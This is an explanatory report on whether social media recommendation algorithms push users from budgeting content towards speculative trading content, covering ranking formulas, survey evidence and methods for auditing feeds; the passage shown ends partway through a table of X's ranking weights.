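# How recommendation algorithms can move users from mild to risky financial content

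## Social media feeds, financial content and levels of risk

Social media platforms such as TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X carry many posts about money. Mild financial content covers budgeting, saving, debt, pensions or diversified funds. Speculative financial content promotes or teaches short-term bets on volatile or leveraged products, such as small crypto tokens, options, futures and contracts for difference. Leverage means trading with borrowed money, or with a product that multiplies gains and losses. Many financial posts come from finfluencers, creators who post about money or investing to a following. A common worry is that recommendation algorithms, which pick posts for each user, lead people from mild to speculative content, and from there into riskier trading.

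### How a feed chooses what to show

That software is a recommender system, which chooses and orders the posts and videos in each user's feed. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into four usual stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast filter that needs little computing power then picks candidates from a pool that can run to billions of items. Next, a model scores each candidate for a particular user at a particular moment, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Finally, the system adjusts the order for other reasons, such as avoiding a run of near-identical clips.

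On most large platforms the score rests on predicted engagement. Engagement is what users do with a post that the platform can record: watching, liking, commenting, sharing, following. In the traditional design a formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight × chance of finishing) + (weight × chance of a like) + (weight × chance of a comment) + …

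In a hypothetical ranking formula, finishing a video has a weight of 1, a like 2 and a comment 5. The model predicts that a certain viewer has a 30% chance of finishing a video on emergency savings, a 4% chance of liking it and a 1% chance of commenting, which gives a score of 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.43. For a clip about same-day options trading, it predicts 45%, 4% and 3%, which gives 0.68, so the options clip ranks first. The formula doesn't account for the risk of options trading or the viewer's finances, though a platform could add a term for them. Moehring and colleagues list scores for an item's informativeness or its likelihood of being spam among the possible inputs to a ranking. But ranking by predicted engagement is the most common approach. TikTok describes its own score as an estimate of how likely the user is to interact with each video, and the highest-scoring videos go into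 the For You feed.

A chronological feed, by contrast, draws only on accounts the user follows and puts the newest post at the top. A viewer who follows the savings channel but not the options trader would see the options clip only if someone they follow shared it. Platforms can also combine the two designs by taking posts only from followed accounts and ranking them by predicted engagement.

X offers an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed as separate tabs, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared them in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned US users to one tab or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic tab, which is X's default. Among those who started on the chronological tab, people who switched to the algorithmic one scored 0.14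 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement than people who stayed. Switching the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance with much confidence. So the algorithmic feed modestly raises engagement, at least for people who were not already used to it.

A chronological feed does not guarantee mild content. Moehring and colleagues point out that it rewards constant, spam-like posting. Anyone who follows ten crypto traders will also see crypto posts all day.

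The system bases its predictions on implicit signals, which it infers from behaviour such as watch time, and explicit signals, which users give deliberately, such as likes. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, use TikTok to illustrate the distinction. Watching a video to the end, or swiping past it after a second, is an implicit signal, while pressing "Not Interested" is an explicit one. On TikTok, that button takes a long press or a trip through the share menu to reach, so some users may not know it exists. Viewers give implicit signals all the time, whether they mean to or not, but these signals are ambiguous. Someone might watch a day trader's clip to the end out of ambition or disbelief, and the platform would record the same watch time in either case.

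### Financial products from safer to riskier

The table shows what might happen to $1,000 in each of the main products that financial content covers. The price moves are invented examples meant to be plausible for each product. They are not forecasts or limits, and they leave out fees.

| Product | What the buyer has | A good outcome | A bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings account | A deposit that earns interest | 4% interest: $1,040 after a year | 1% interest while prices rise 3%: $1,010, but about $20 less buying power |
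| Diversified fund | Small holdings in hundreds of companies | Up 15%: $1,150 | Down 20%: $800 |
| Single share | Part of one company | Up 40%: $1,400 | Down 60%: $400, or nothing if the company fails |
| Large cryptocurrency, such as bitcoin | A widely traded digital coin | Up 100%: $2,000 | Down 70%: $300 |
| Small token or memecoin | A coin whose price depends mostly on online attention | Up tenfold: $10,000 | Down 99%: $10, if anyone is still buying |
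| Short-dated option | The right to buy or sell at a set price for a few days | $3,000 (see below) | $0 |
| Future or contract for difference, with 20-to-1 leverage | A contract on the price of $20,000 worth of an asset | Asset up 5%: $2,000 | Asset down 5%: $0, and in some cases a debt |

To explain the last two rows, suppose a share costs $50, and an option gives its holder the right to buy that share at $52 until Friday. The option costs $1 per share (the premium), so $1,000 buys the right over 1,000 shares. If the share ends the week at $55, the right is worth $3 a share, or $3,000 in total. If it ends at $51.50, the right is worthless and the buyer loses the whole $1,000, even though the share rose by 3%. To profit, the buyer has to be right about the direction, size and timing of the move. Moneysmart, the consumer website of the Australian regulator ASIC, explains that a buyer can lose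 no more than the premium and fees. Someone who sells options can lose far more. Options with shorter lives can lose value faster, and in a warning about online brokers, ASIC (2026) told retail investors that leveraged products of this kind can wipe out an investment within hours.

A contract for difference, or CFD, is an agreement between a trader and a provider in which one pays the other the change in an asset's price between the opening and closing of the contract. The trader never owns the asset and puts down only a small deposit, called the margin. In an example from Moneysmart, $5,000 supports a position of $100,000, so the trader can lose the entire deposit if the price moves 5% in the wrong direction. A future is a binding contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date. It also requires only a small deposit, and daily settlement can force a trader out at a loss before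 that date. Australian rules stop retail CFD clients from losing more than the balance of their trading account. Clients whom a provider classes as wholesale may lack this protection and can end up owing money.

At least 68% of Australian retail clients who traded CFDs lost money on them in the 2023–24 financial year. ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) puts their number at 133,674. Among retail clients who traded CFDs on options, 85% made a net loss.

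The UK has an official risk scale that runs in much the same order. Under *DISC 5 Risk and return information* (2026), a chapter of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) rulebook, firms give packaged investments and derivatives a risk score from 1 to 10. The score starts from volatility, which measures how widely returns vary around their average. Firms normally take the standard deviation of ten years of weekly returns and multiply it by the square root of 52 to get an annual figure. A fund with a weekly standard deviation of 2% has an annual volatility of about 14% and scores 6. At 7% a week, annual volatility passes 50% and the score is 10. Derivatives, including CFDs, start at 9 whatever their price history, and any product that can lose more than the investor put in must score 10. Firms have been able to adopt the new regime since April 2026, and the FCA's *Supporting informed decision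 making* (2025) sets June 2027 as the date it takes full effect. Because the scale covers only packaged products and derivatives, it doesn't score shares or coins that people buy directly, so their places in the table above are a judgement.

Risk depends on how much someone invests and how long they can hold the investment, as well as on the product. A saver with $20,000 who loses $100 on a memecoin has lost 0.5% of their savings. If the same saver puts all $20,000 into a diversified fund and the fund falls by 20%, they lose $4,000. Someone who can leave the fund alone for ten years may see it recover, while someone who needs the money next month cannot wait. The FCA requires firms to warn, where it applies, that a product may be much riskier for people who sell before the recommended time. The riskiness of the products in a feed can therefore differ from the risk a viewer takes. A viewer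 who is shown increasingly risky products may only ever stake small amounts, while someone who watches only videos about index funds can take a reckless risk by borrowing to buy one.

### Who gets investing information from social media

The best recent US figures come from *Finfluencer Followers and Social Media Scrollers* (Ko, Green and colleagues, 2026), a brief for the investor-education foundation of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. It draws on an online survey, conducted between July and December 2024, of 2,861 people with investments outside their retirement accounts. Of these, 29% relied at least somewhat on social media groups or message boards when deciding what to invest in, and 26% at least sometimes made investment decisions on the recommendation of a social media personality. Both were far more common among investors under 35 (60% and 61%) than among those aged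 55 and over (9% and 6%).

The social media users knew slightly less than other investors but thought they knew more. They answered 42% of the questions in a ten-question quiz correctly, compared with 47% for non-users, yet 63% of them rated their own knowledge as high, compared with 53% of non-users. When asked about an investment with a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year, an offer with all the marks of a fraud, 69% of users said they would put money into it, compared with 42% of non-users.

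Users also reported more actual fraud. About 13% believed that a fraudster had targeted them in the past year, compared with 3% of non-users. Among those who believed this, 68% of users and 29% of non-users had lost money, so about 9% of all users and 1% of all non-users reported a loss. The difference is large, but the loss rates among targets come from small groups of roughly 110 users and 60 non-users. People who lose money are also more likely to remember being targeted than people who just deleted a text message, which may push up the loss rate in both groups.

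The survey cannot show whether feeds explain any of this, because its question combined social media groups with message boards and did not cover what recommender systems had shown respondents. Users also differed from non-users in ways that may well have preceded their social media use. About 60% of users invested partly for entertainment, compared with 18% of non-users. This is consistent with self-selection, in which people who already want risk seek out risky content or platforms and the result resembles an effect of the feed. Ko and colleagues found that the higher fraud losses remained after they allowed for age, investment knowledge and other characteristics, but a taste for excitement is not among the controls they list. Users consulted an average of 7.6 other sources of information, against 4.0 for non-users, and were more than twice as likely to have checked a financial professional's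 background, which does not fit the picture of people who see a clip and buy at once.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) commissioned a survey of 1,127 Australians aged 18 to 28 in November and December 2025. ASIC (2026) reported that 63% of them used social media for financial information and that 23% owned cryptocurrency. Of the crypto owners, 29% said they made short-term trades based on social media or influencer content. These traders made up about 7% of the full sample, or some 75 people.

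A survey of this kind cannot establish ASIC's headline claim that social media "fuels riskier financial decisions". Some figures in the fuller tables of ASIC's *Gen Z Financial Behaviours Report 2026* (2026) also do not fit the claim well. Crypto ownership among young adults rose from 9% in 2023 to 23% in 2025, but over the same period the share using YouTube for financial guidance fell from 33% to 30%, the share using TikTok fell from 23% to 17%, and the share using Instagram stayed at 19%. The price of bitcoin rose steeply in those years and is an obvious alternative explanation for the growth in ownership. Young adults were about twice as likely as older ones to own crypto, but 66% of young owners and 64% of older owners did at least some short-term or speculative trading, even though the older age group relies on social media much less. Feeds may still have an effect, but rising ownership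 among heavy users of social media is weak evidence for one.

In a third survey, conducted in April 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asked more than 5,000 US adults what they had done as a result of financial advice from different sources. Among those who took advice from social media, 27.3% had bought or sold cryptocurrency because of it, compared with 12.8% for advice from family and friends and 9.6% for advice from financial advisers. But the most common response to social media advice was to make a budget, at 43%.

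The three surveys show that people who take financial guidance from social media are younger, more confident and more involved with crypto than people who do not. These are only associations, and the surveys do not show which came first.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that feeds lead people into risky trading combines five claims, any one of which could be false while the others are true.

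1. **Feeds serve more of what a user responds to.** This is reinforcement, and it applies to cookery as much as to crypto.

2. **Risky financial content draws more response than mild content.** The comparison has to hold for the same viewers. If options clips get long watch times only because options traders watch them, it says little about someone who came for budgeting tips.

3. **So feeds that begin with mild content move towards risky content.** This is escalation, a rise over time in the risk level of what the feed shows, beyond what a comparison account sees. It does not follow from reinforcement alone. A viewer who finishes every budgeting video and skips every options clip gives the system reason to show more budgeting. The feed has to try riskier clips on people who did not ask for them, and enough of those people have to respond.

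4. **Seeing such content makes people take more risk with their money.** People watch plenty of things they never do. Evidence for this premise has to come from purchases, trades or stakes, and it has to deal with self-selection.

5. **The design of the ranking is a cause, so another design would lead to less risk-taking.** Content can change behaviour without the ranking being to blame. Someone who hears about a token from a friend, searches for it and follows three accounts that promote it will go on seeing it in a chronological feed, and a change in the ranking would do little for that person.

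## What counts as escalation and how it is measured

Suppose a feed shows a new user 20 financial videos in the first week, and 2 of them promote speculative products. In the fourth week it shows the same user 40 financial videos, and 16 promote speculative products. The speculative share has gone from 10% to 40%. Whether this is escalation depends on a comparison account, a second account that starts in the same place and differs only in the behaviour under study. If the comparison account's speculative share rose from 10% to 30% over the same weeks, most of the rise had nothing to do with what the first user did. Escalation is the remainder:

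escalation = (late share − early share, test account) − (late share − early share, comparison account)

= (40% − 10%) − (30% − 10%) = 10 percentage points

The share is calculated from only the financial videos, not everything in the feed. A researcher can replace the share with an average score on a finer risk scale without changing the formula. A negative result means that the feed grew milder relative to the comparison.

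### Changes that look like escalation

A feed can show far more financial content without the mix becoming riskier. For example, an account's first 100 videos might include 8 mild and 2 speculative financial videos, and its next 100 might include 40 and 10. The user now sees five times as many speculative videos, which may well affect what they buy. But the speculative share of the financial videos is 20% both times, so this is reinforcement alone. A closely related idea in research on politics is the filter bubble, which *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes as a feed of like-minded sources that can form when a platform ranks posts by predicted engagement.

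Reinforcement, in which recommendations change because of how the user responds, can still produce escalation, which is a change towards riskier content, but an audit has to measure the two separately. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, using 68 automated accounts to track how three ratios changed over time: videos that matched the account's interests to unrelated videos, videos on a polarising topic to videos on cooking, and videos that supported a position to videos that opposed it. For finance, the matching ratios would be financial to other videos, speculative to mild videos (the ratio that tracks risk), and videos that promote a product to videos that warn about it.

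Widening is a change of subject at the same level of risk. Someone who watches budgeting videos may start to get videos on tax returns or second jobs, and someone who watches memecoin videos may start to get videos on options trading, which is also speculative. Some of this is exploration, in which the system shows users items outside their known interests to learn how they respond. Both changes will show up in an audit that counts new topics, but not in one that scores risk.

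An audit should record advertisements, since users see them, but count them separately from ordinary posts because their place in the feed is paid for. If a trading app buys more ads in the fourth week, the feed gets riskier even though the ranking of ordinary posts hasn't changed. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, found that about one in four videos shown to their automated accounts was an advertisement, so counting ads and ordinary posts together could easily distort a result. Unlabelled promotions are harder to classify. When a token's issuer secretly pays a finfluencer to praise it, the post still goes through the ordinary ranking, so it should be counted with the ordinary posts.

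A similar problem arises when users would have found the content by searching. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of Amazon shoppers who come for winter gloves and click on a recommended hat. Analysts who count such clicks have attributed roughly 10–30% of site activity to recommendations. But some of those shoppers would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation changed only how they reached the page. Likewise, a saver who has already decided to buy bitcoin will find videos about it whether or not the feed recommends them.

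### Three hard cases

A saver searches for "Bitcoin" once, out of curiosity, and watches one result. The next day, crypto videos appear in the feed. Bitcoin explainers count as reinforcement because the user asked about bitcoin, even though it is riskier than a savings account. Escalation is then measured from the level of risk the user searched for. If the feed then moves to leveraged futures, that may be escalation, and the right comparison is an account that ran the same search on the same day and then gave every video the same attention.

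The saver may also lose interest, and then it matters how long crypto videos keep appearing. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with political content. Their automated accounts watched 30 videos from the history of someone who watched a lot of far-right videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations matched those of a centrist viewer. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90. A feed that kept recommending crypto for a while after one search would fit this pattern of slow decay, which is different from escalation.

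A feed's risk level doesn't go up when it fills with warnings about options, because a regulator's clip on how option buyers lose money doesn't promote or teach such bets. Software that sorts videos by topic will miss this. In *How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2023) compared videos by the words in their titles and descriptions, and they acknowledge that an anti-vaccine text and a rebuttal of it score as very similar. The resulting error could be large. When Pecher and colleagues ran accounts that sought out flat-earth videos, they counted 53 videos that debunked the idea. Accounts that had sought out the debunking got an average of only 8 videos on the topic in 15 days. If finance works the same way, an options enthusiast may see more warnings than a sceptic, and a simple topic count would wrongly raise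 the enthusiast's risk level.

Recommendations might still lead viewers from a warning to riskier content. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, cites a study in which users could get from a video against extremism to an extremist one within two clicks. If a warning about options leads to a video that sells an options course, the second video counts as escalation. Some clips both warn and sell, like the one in which a trader describes losing $30,000 and then advertises a course. A reasonable rule is to code such a clip by what the creator urges viewers to do.

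The third case is a boom, when crypto prices rise, creators post more about crypto, and everyone's feed becomes riskier. If risk rises by the same amount in the test and comparison accounts' feeds, escalation is zero, although both users see riskier content than before. That content may still affect what people buy. A result of zero only rules out that the feed became riskier in response to this particular user.

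If the ranking pushes popular crypto posts to all users alike, a comparison between two accounts on the same algorithmic feed will miss the effect, because both accounts will show the rise and the subtraction will remove it. To detect it, researchers need a comparison outside the ranking, such as a chronological feed. The two accounts should also start at the same level. Suppose a boom doubles the speculative share on both, from 20% to 40% on the test account and from 5% to 10% on the comparison account. Subtracting the 5-point rise from the 20-point rise gives 15 points of escalation, even though both shares grew by the same factor.

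Pecher and colleagues ran into a real version of the boom problem. In January 2026 they had four accounts show equal interest in both sides of US politics. Most of the political videos shown to the accounts opposed the right, and the balance shifted slightly further against the right during the audit. The researchers acknowledge that events in the US at the time may partly explain this.

### A three-state example

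A small model shows how a feed can appear to drift towards speculation. Each video is mild, speculative or other (not about money), and the probability that the next video is of a given type depends only on the current video's type. A sequence with this property is a Markov chain. The probabilities below are invented.

| Current video | Next is mild | Next is speculative | Next is other |
|---|---|---|---|
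| Mild | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Speculative | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If the first video is mild, the second is speculative with a chance of 0.2. For the third, add up the three ways of getting there: (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.28. For the fourth the chance is 0.312. The increases keep shrinking, and the shares settle at values that one more step leaves unchanged. Call these long-run shares m, s and o:

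m = 0.5m + 0.1s + 0.3o

s = 0.2m + 0.6s + 0.2o

o = 0.3m + 0.3s + 0.5o

m + s + o = 1

Since m + o = 1 − s, the equation for s becomes s = 0.2(1 − s) + 0.6s, which gives s = 0.2/0.6, or 33.3%. In the same way, o = 0.3(1 − o) + 0.5o gives o = 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. That leaves 29.2% for m.

So an account that starts on a budgeting video and one that starts on a speculative video end up with the same mix, in which speculative content makes up a third of the feed and 53% of the financial videos. For the account that starts on a speculative video, the chance of a speculative video falls from 1 to 0.6, then 0.44, then 0.376, and on towards one third. A researcher who followed only the first account would report that the feed makes viewing riskier, while one who followed only the second would report that the same process makes it less risky.

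The long-run shares show escalation only when compared with those of another account. If an account that shows no interest in finance also ends up at 33.3% speculative, that share is the platform's usual mix, not escalation. Suppose instead that the comparison account has the same chances after a speculative video as after a mild one (0.5 mild, 0.2 speculative and 0.3 other). Its long-run shares are then 42.5% mild, 20% speculative and 37.5% other, so 32% of its financial videos are speculative, compared with 53% for the first account. Both accounts started at zero, so escalation is 53 − 32 = 21 percentage points.

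The table also shows that the 21-point difference comes entirely from the 0.6 chance that one speculative video leads to another. A mild video leads to a speculative one with a chance of 0.2, the same as a video unrelated to money, so watching budgeting clips does not make speculative ones more likely.

The starting point eventually stops mattering in this chain, but it can matter a great deal when the recommender has a longer memory. Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, begin with a recommender that stores a user's last ten videos and recommends each of two types with probability equal to its share of the ten. Suppose the types are mild and speculative, and the user watches every recommendation. Eventually all ten videos will be of one type, and the other type will never be recommended again. If nine of the ten are mild and the latest is speculative,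 the chance of ending up with only speculative videos is 10 in 55, or 18%. If the speculative video is the oldest of the ten, the chance is 1 in 55. The chances differ because the latest video will influence ten more recommendations before it drops out of the record, and the oldest only one. The 55 is the sum of these counts over all ten videos.

### What a measurement needs

Someone has to score each video for risk. A workable scheme could follow the order of financial products from safer to riskier:

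| Score | Main subject of the video |
|---|---|
| None | Not about money |
| 1 | Budgeting, saving, debt |
| 2 | Pensions, diversified funds |
| 3 | Single shares, large cryptocurrencies |
| 4 | Small tokens, options, futures, contracts for difference, borrowing to invest |

The risk level of a feed is the average score of its financial videos, excluding those that warn against a product. Coders would separately mark whether the creator promotes, explains or warns against the product, and whether the post is an ad.

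At least two coders should score the same sample of videos without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement can overstate how reliable their scores are, because some of it happens by chance. If each coder calls 90 of 100 videos mild and 10 speculative, they will agree on about 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so agreement on 90 is only moderately good. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance, is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

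Large audits collect too many videos for people to score. Pecher and colleagues collected more than 80,000 and used a language model, GPT-4.1, to label them. On 350 videos that they had also labelled by hand, the model got the topic right 95–98% of the time and the position right 90–100% of the time, though the position figures are based on only 50 videos per topic. Adding a transcript of the soundtrack made the labels more accurate, especially for position, and would probably also help with finance clips whose captions contain little information. The same model also chose which videos the accounts watched, so a systematic mistake would affect both the accounts' behaviour and the measurement.

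Scoring whole channels takes less work than scoring individual videos, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this for political slant. It would work badly for a finance channel that covers index funds in one video and options in another.

A graded scale can measure the size of a change. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* scored videos from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). As automated accounts followed recommendations deeper, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very right ones. These shifts were statistically significant but covered only 1–2% of the scale. An audit of financial recommendations could easily find a similarly small but statistically significant rise in risk.

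Researchers have to start the test account on mild content and take a baseline measurement of its feed. Pecher and colleagues built up each interest by searching for a topic and watching 25 matching videos. For a saver, the searches might be "emergency fund" or "pay off debt". An audit that starts with a search for crypto can measure reinforcement, but it can't measure the move from mild to speculative content.

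Results from Mosnar and colleagues show that a test account can be misleading without a control. They used a fall in the average view count of recommended videos as a sign that TikTok was moving an account towards niche content. Between the first 125 videos and the last 125, the average fell by 64% for accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects or by chosen creators, and by 66% for control accounts that watched videos but liked none. Without the controls, the 64% fall would have looked like a strong effect of liking.

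Researchers repeat runs because accounts that behave identically can be shown different videos by chance. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two such accounts at the same time, the hashtags on their videos overlapped by only 10% on average. In the three-state example, the speculative share of a 100-video run has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so two identical accounts will often differ by 10 points by chance. With 20 accounts in each group, the typical gap between the two group averages is about 2 points.

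### Ways of running an audit

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with set behaviour and record what the platform shows them. They control everything the account does, so they can change one thing and see how the recommendations change. Le Merrer and colleagues ran YouTube accounts that watched only children's channels alongside control accounts that watched random videos from the homepage. At the start, about 6% of the recommendations to both groups were videos for children. That share stayed the same for the control accounts but rose to about 58% for the others, mostly within the first three videos.

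But real people do not behave like this. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to examine why audits with bots had found that YouTube favoured extreme content while studies of real viewers had not found that recommendations drove people to it. The simulation had 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right, with a small but keen audience for the extreme topics. When users picked at random from their recommendations, the far-right share for those who had started with one far-right item rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. When users picked according to taste, they consumed less extreme content on average than they would have chosen freely from the whole catalogue.

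This result arises because the content is niche, whatever its politics, so it could also apply to options trading. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues got it from one simple model with one set of numbers, which they offer only as a possible explanation. The model also keeps users' tastes fixed, whereas part of the worry about financial feeds is that a saver's tastes will change. Still, a bot that plays every options clip to the end shows how the system treats someone who does that, but not how many savers would.

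Platforms also try to keep bots out. TikTok banned 5 of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. When the researchers requested TikTok's data on their accounts, the watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website. The bots had pressed the like button, but the recommender system may never have received those likes.

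Test accounts behave more realistically when they copy real people's viewing histories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues chose 125 histories from the desktop browsing records of a US panel of 87,988 people. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Of the other three, one always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. The four paths hardly differed for people with centrist tastes. For heavy viewers of far-right channels, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person had watched.

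A financial version could copy savers' viewing histories and check whether the accounts that follow recommendations reach speculative videos sooner than the savers did. Kaplan and colleagues also use copied accounts, to test TikTok's user controls. Copying histories does not fully separate users' choices from YouTube's recommendations, because a real history already contains videos that YouTube recommended. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from phones.

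Researchers can study real users directly through donated data. People covered by EU data protection law can request the records a platform holds on them and give them to researchers. These records can cover long periods of ordinary use, but they can't show what a donor would have done with a different feed, and people who volunteer their data may be unusual. TikTok's watch history is close to a list of what the feed served, while YouTube's lists only what the user chose. Because YouTube's history leaves out the recommendations users passed over, it can't show whether YouTube's recommendations became riskier.

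A browser extension can record both the recommendations people are shown and the choices they make. *Systematic review* describes one such study, in which 9.2% of participants watched at least one video from an extremist channel. An extension alone provides no comparison account, but researchers can add a comparison by using it to change the feed for a random half of the participants. Browser extensions don't record what people watch in phone apps.

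The newest design puts a language model in charge of the account. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from US election day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census data and survey research on political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. For every post, GPT-4o read the text and decided, in character, whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. The main measure compares the two:

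amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were amplified by 39%, which implies they made up about 5.4% of For You. Political posts were amplified by only 14%, but they started at 38% of Following, so the algorithmic feed added more of them in absolute terms. An audit of finance would also have to choose whether to emphasize relative or absolute change, because speculative posts may be rare. A rise from 1% to 2% could be reported as 100% amplification or as one extra post in a hundred.

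Because they used fixed personas, Morosini and colleagues knew each account's politics from the start, whereas researchers who study live users often have to infer their tastes from behaviour that the feed has already shaped. X amplified toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear amplification for right-leaning ones. The team could also change the age, gender or location visible to X while keeping the persona the same. Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect. Of 252 effects for particular personas, 26 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance alone. Researchers could use the same method to test financial content by giving several accounts the same cautious-saver persona, setting the displayed age to 22 on some and 60 on others, and comparing how much crypto content each group gets.

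The amplification figure, however, is an average over the whole period, so it does not measure escalation. A gap that was there on the first day and a gap that grew from nothing can give the same number. To measure escalation, researchers would have to follow the gap from day to day. For You also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the figure combines the effect of ranking with the effect of a larger pool of posts.

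It is unclear how closely the agents resemble people. Morosini and colleagues instructed theirs to like, follow or open replies at least once every five posts, which many users never do. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of agents on the platform Moltbook, found that popularity and network structure dominated the agents' behaviour and that the agents gave weaker signals of individual taste than people do. If agents with personas share this trait, an audit that uses them may understate how far a feed adapts to a person. Agents do have a practical advantage over scripts. Mosnar and colleagues had to repair their code several times because TikTok's web page kept changing, while the agents in *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can adapt to a new screen layout.

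### How the choice of method changes the findings

Chandio and colleagues tested how the set-up of a YouTube audit affects its results. Their accounts first watched 32 training videos, which were either fringe or mainstream treatments of the same topics, and then one starting video. The accounts then followed recommendations ten steps deep along five paths. The researchers changed one feature of the set-up at a time and ran both versions in parallel, so that each pair of accounts reached the same position within seconds of each other. They also compared runs with identical settings to see how much variation came from chance.

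Starting with a mainstream video instead of a fringe one raised the average view count of the recommended videos by 1.5 million after mainstream training and by 2.9 million after fringe training. Changing all 32 training videos had effects of 0.8 and 1.8 million. Chandio and colleagues conclude that the latest video can outweigh a long history. An audit that played 32 budgeting videos and then one options clip might therefore find a feed full of options videos and report rapid escalation, even though it had mostly measured the response to the last video. However, the researchers used only one starting video of each kind, a fringe clip about immigration and a hugely popular one about Will Smith slapping Chris Rock, so part of the effect may be specific to those two clips.

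The recommendations also changed with distance from the starting video. The first ones averaged 13.7 million views and came from a wider range of channels than those ten steps later, which averaged 6.0 million. A researcher who stops after one click will therefore see YouTube recommending mainstream videos but miss the shift towards less popular ones.

Several other choices made no detectable difference, including watching 10% of each training video instead of all of it and using a browser cookie instead of a logged-in account. These results could save auditors a lot of money, but they are weak evidence that the choices are harmless. Each setting had only about four runs, and the margin of error for watching 25% of each video instead of 50% ran from 3.5 million fewer views to 1.5 million more. In their own tests, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that logged-out accounts got different recommendations,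 and they used logged-in accounts throughout.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion, even when the recordings are the same. Mosnar and colleagues compared TikTok accounts in the US with accounts in other countries. On a strict measure of shared hashtags, the US accounts overlapped with each other by 25–38%, and with most of the foreign accounts by about a tenth as much. On a lenient measure, which treats two videos as alike if they share one hashtag, the figures were 80–90% and about 65%. Location seems to change the feed far more on the strict measure than on the lenient one.

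An audit's length can also reverse its result. In the same study, accounts that liked videos on their chosen subjects at first saw the share of those subjects fall, and it began to rise only after about 1,000 videos. Researchers running a shorter audit would have concluded that liking videos on a subject reduces its share, although this finding is uncertain because some likes were missing from TikTok's records.

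Findings also go out of date. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that after 224 videos, or 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok was showing to an account with an interest in sadness and depression were depression-related. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, tried to repeat this from Finland and found little or no personalisation for any interest. Aarne thinks TikTok had probably changed its system, and TikTok announced in December 2021 that it was adjusting its recommendations to add variety. But the newspaper never published its methods in detail, so a difference in set-up could also explain the result. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated two academic audits of TikTok in early 2025, they found that watch time had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas the earlier studies had found that following a creator did. The work took about nine person-months,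 partly because the published code was incomplete or no longer available.

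## How a feed learns from its users and reinforces what they watch

The first premise is that feeds serve more of what a user responds to. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape what people watch, and the record of what they watched shapes later recommendations. X publishes much of the code behind its For You feed, so outsiders can study how this loop works in a real system.

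### One turn of the loop

When someone opens X's For You feed, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. The notes that X (2026) released with its code in May describe two sources of candidate posts. One is a store of recent posts from followed accounts. The other is a search across the whole platform, in which a model converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers (embeddings) and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Crypto posts can therefore be candidates even for a saver who follows no crypto accounts.

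After filters remove duplicates, old posts and posts the user has already seen, a neural network predicts the chance that this user will take each of a long list of actions. The score is the usual weighted sum, with a predicted chance p and a weight w for each action:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The actions include pressing "Not interested", muting, blocking and reporting, all of which have negative weights.

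X added its working weights to the public code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The table uses four of these weights to score two posts for one cautious saver. The predicted chances are invented, and the real formula has many more terms.

| Action | Weight, August 2026 | Chance for a savings post | Chance for an options post |
|---|---|---|---|
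| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 3% |
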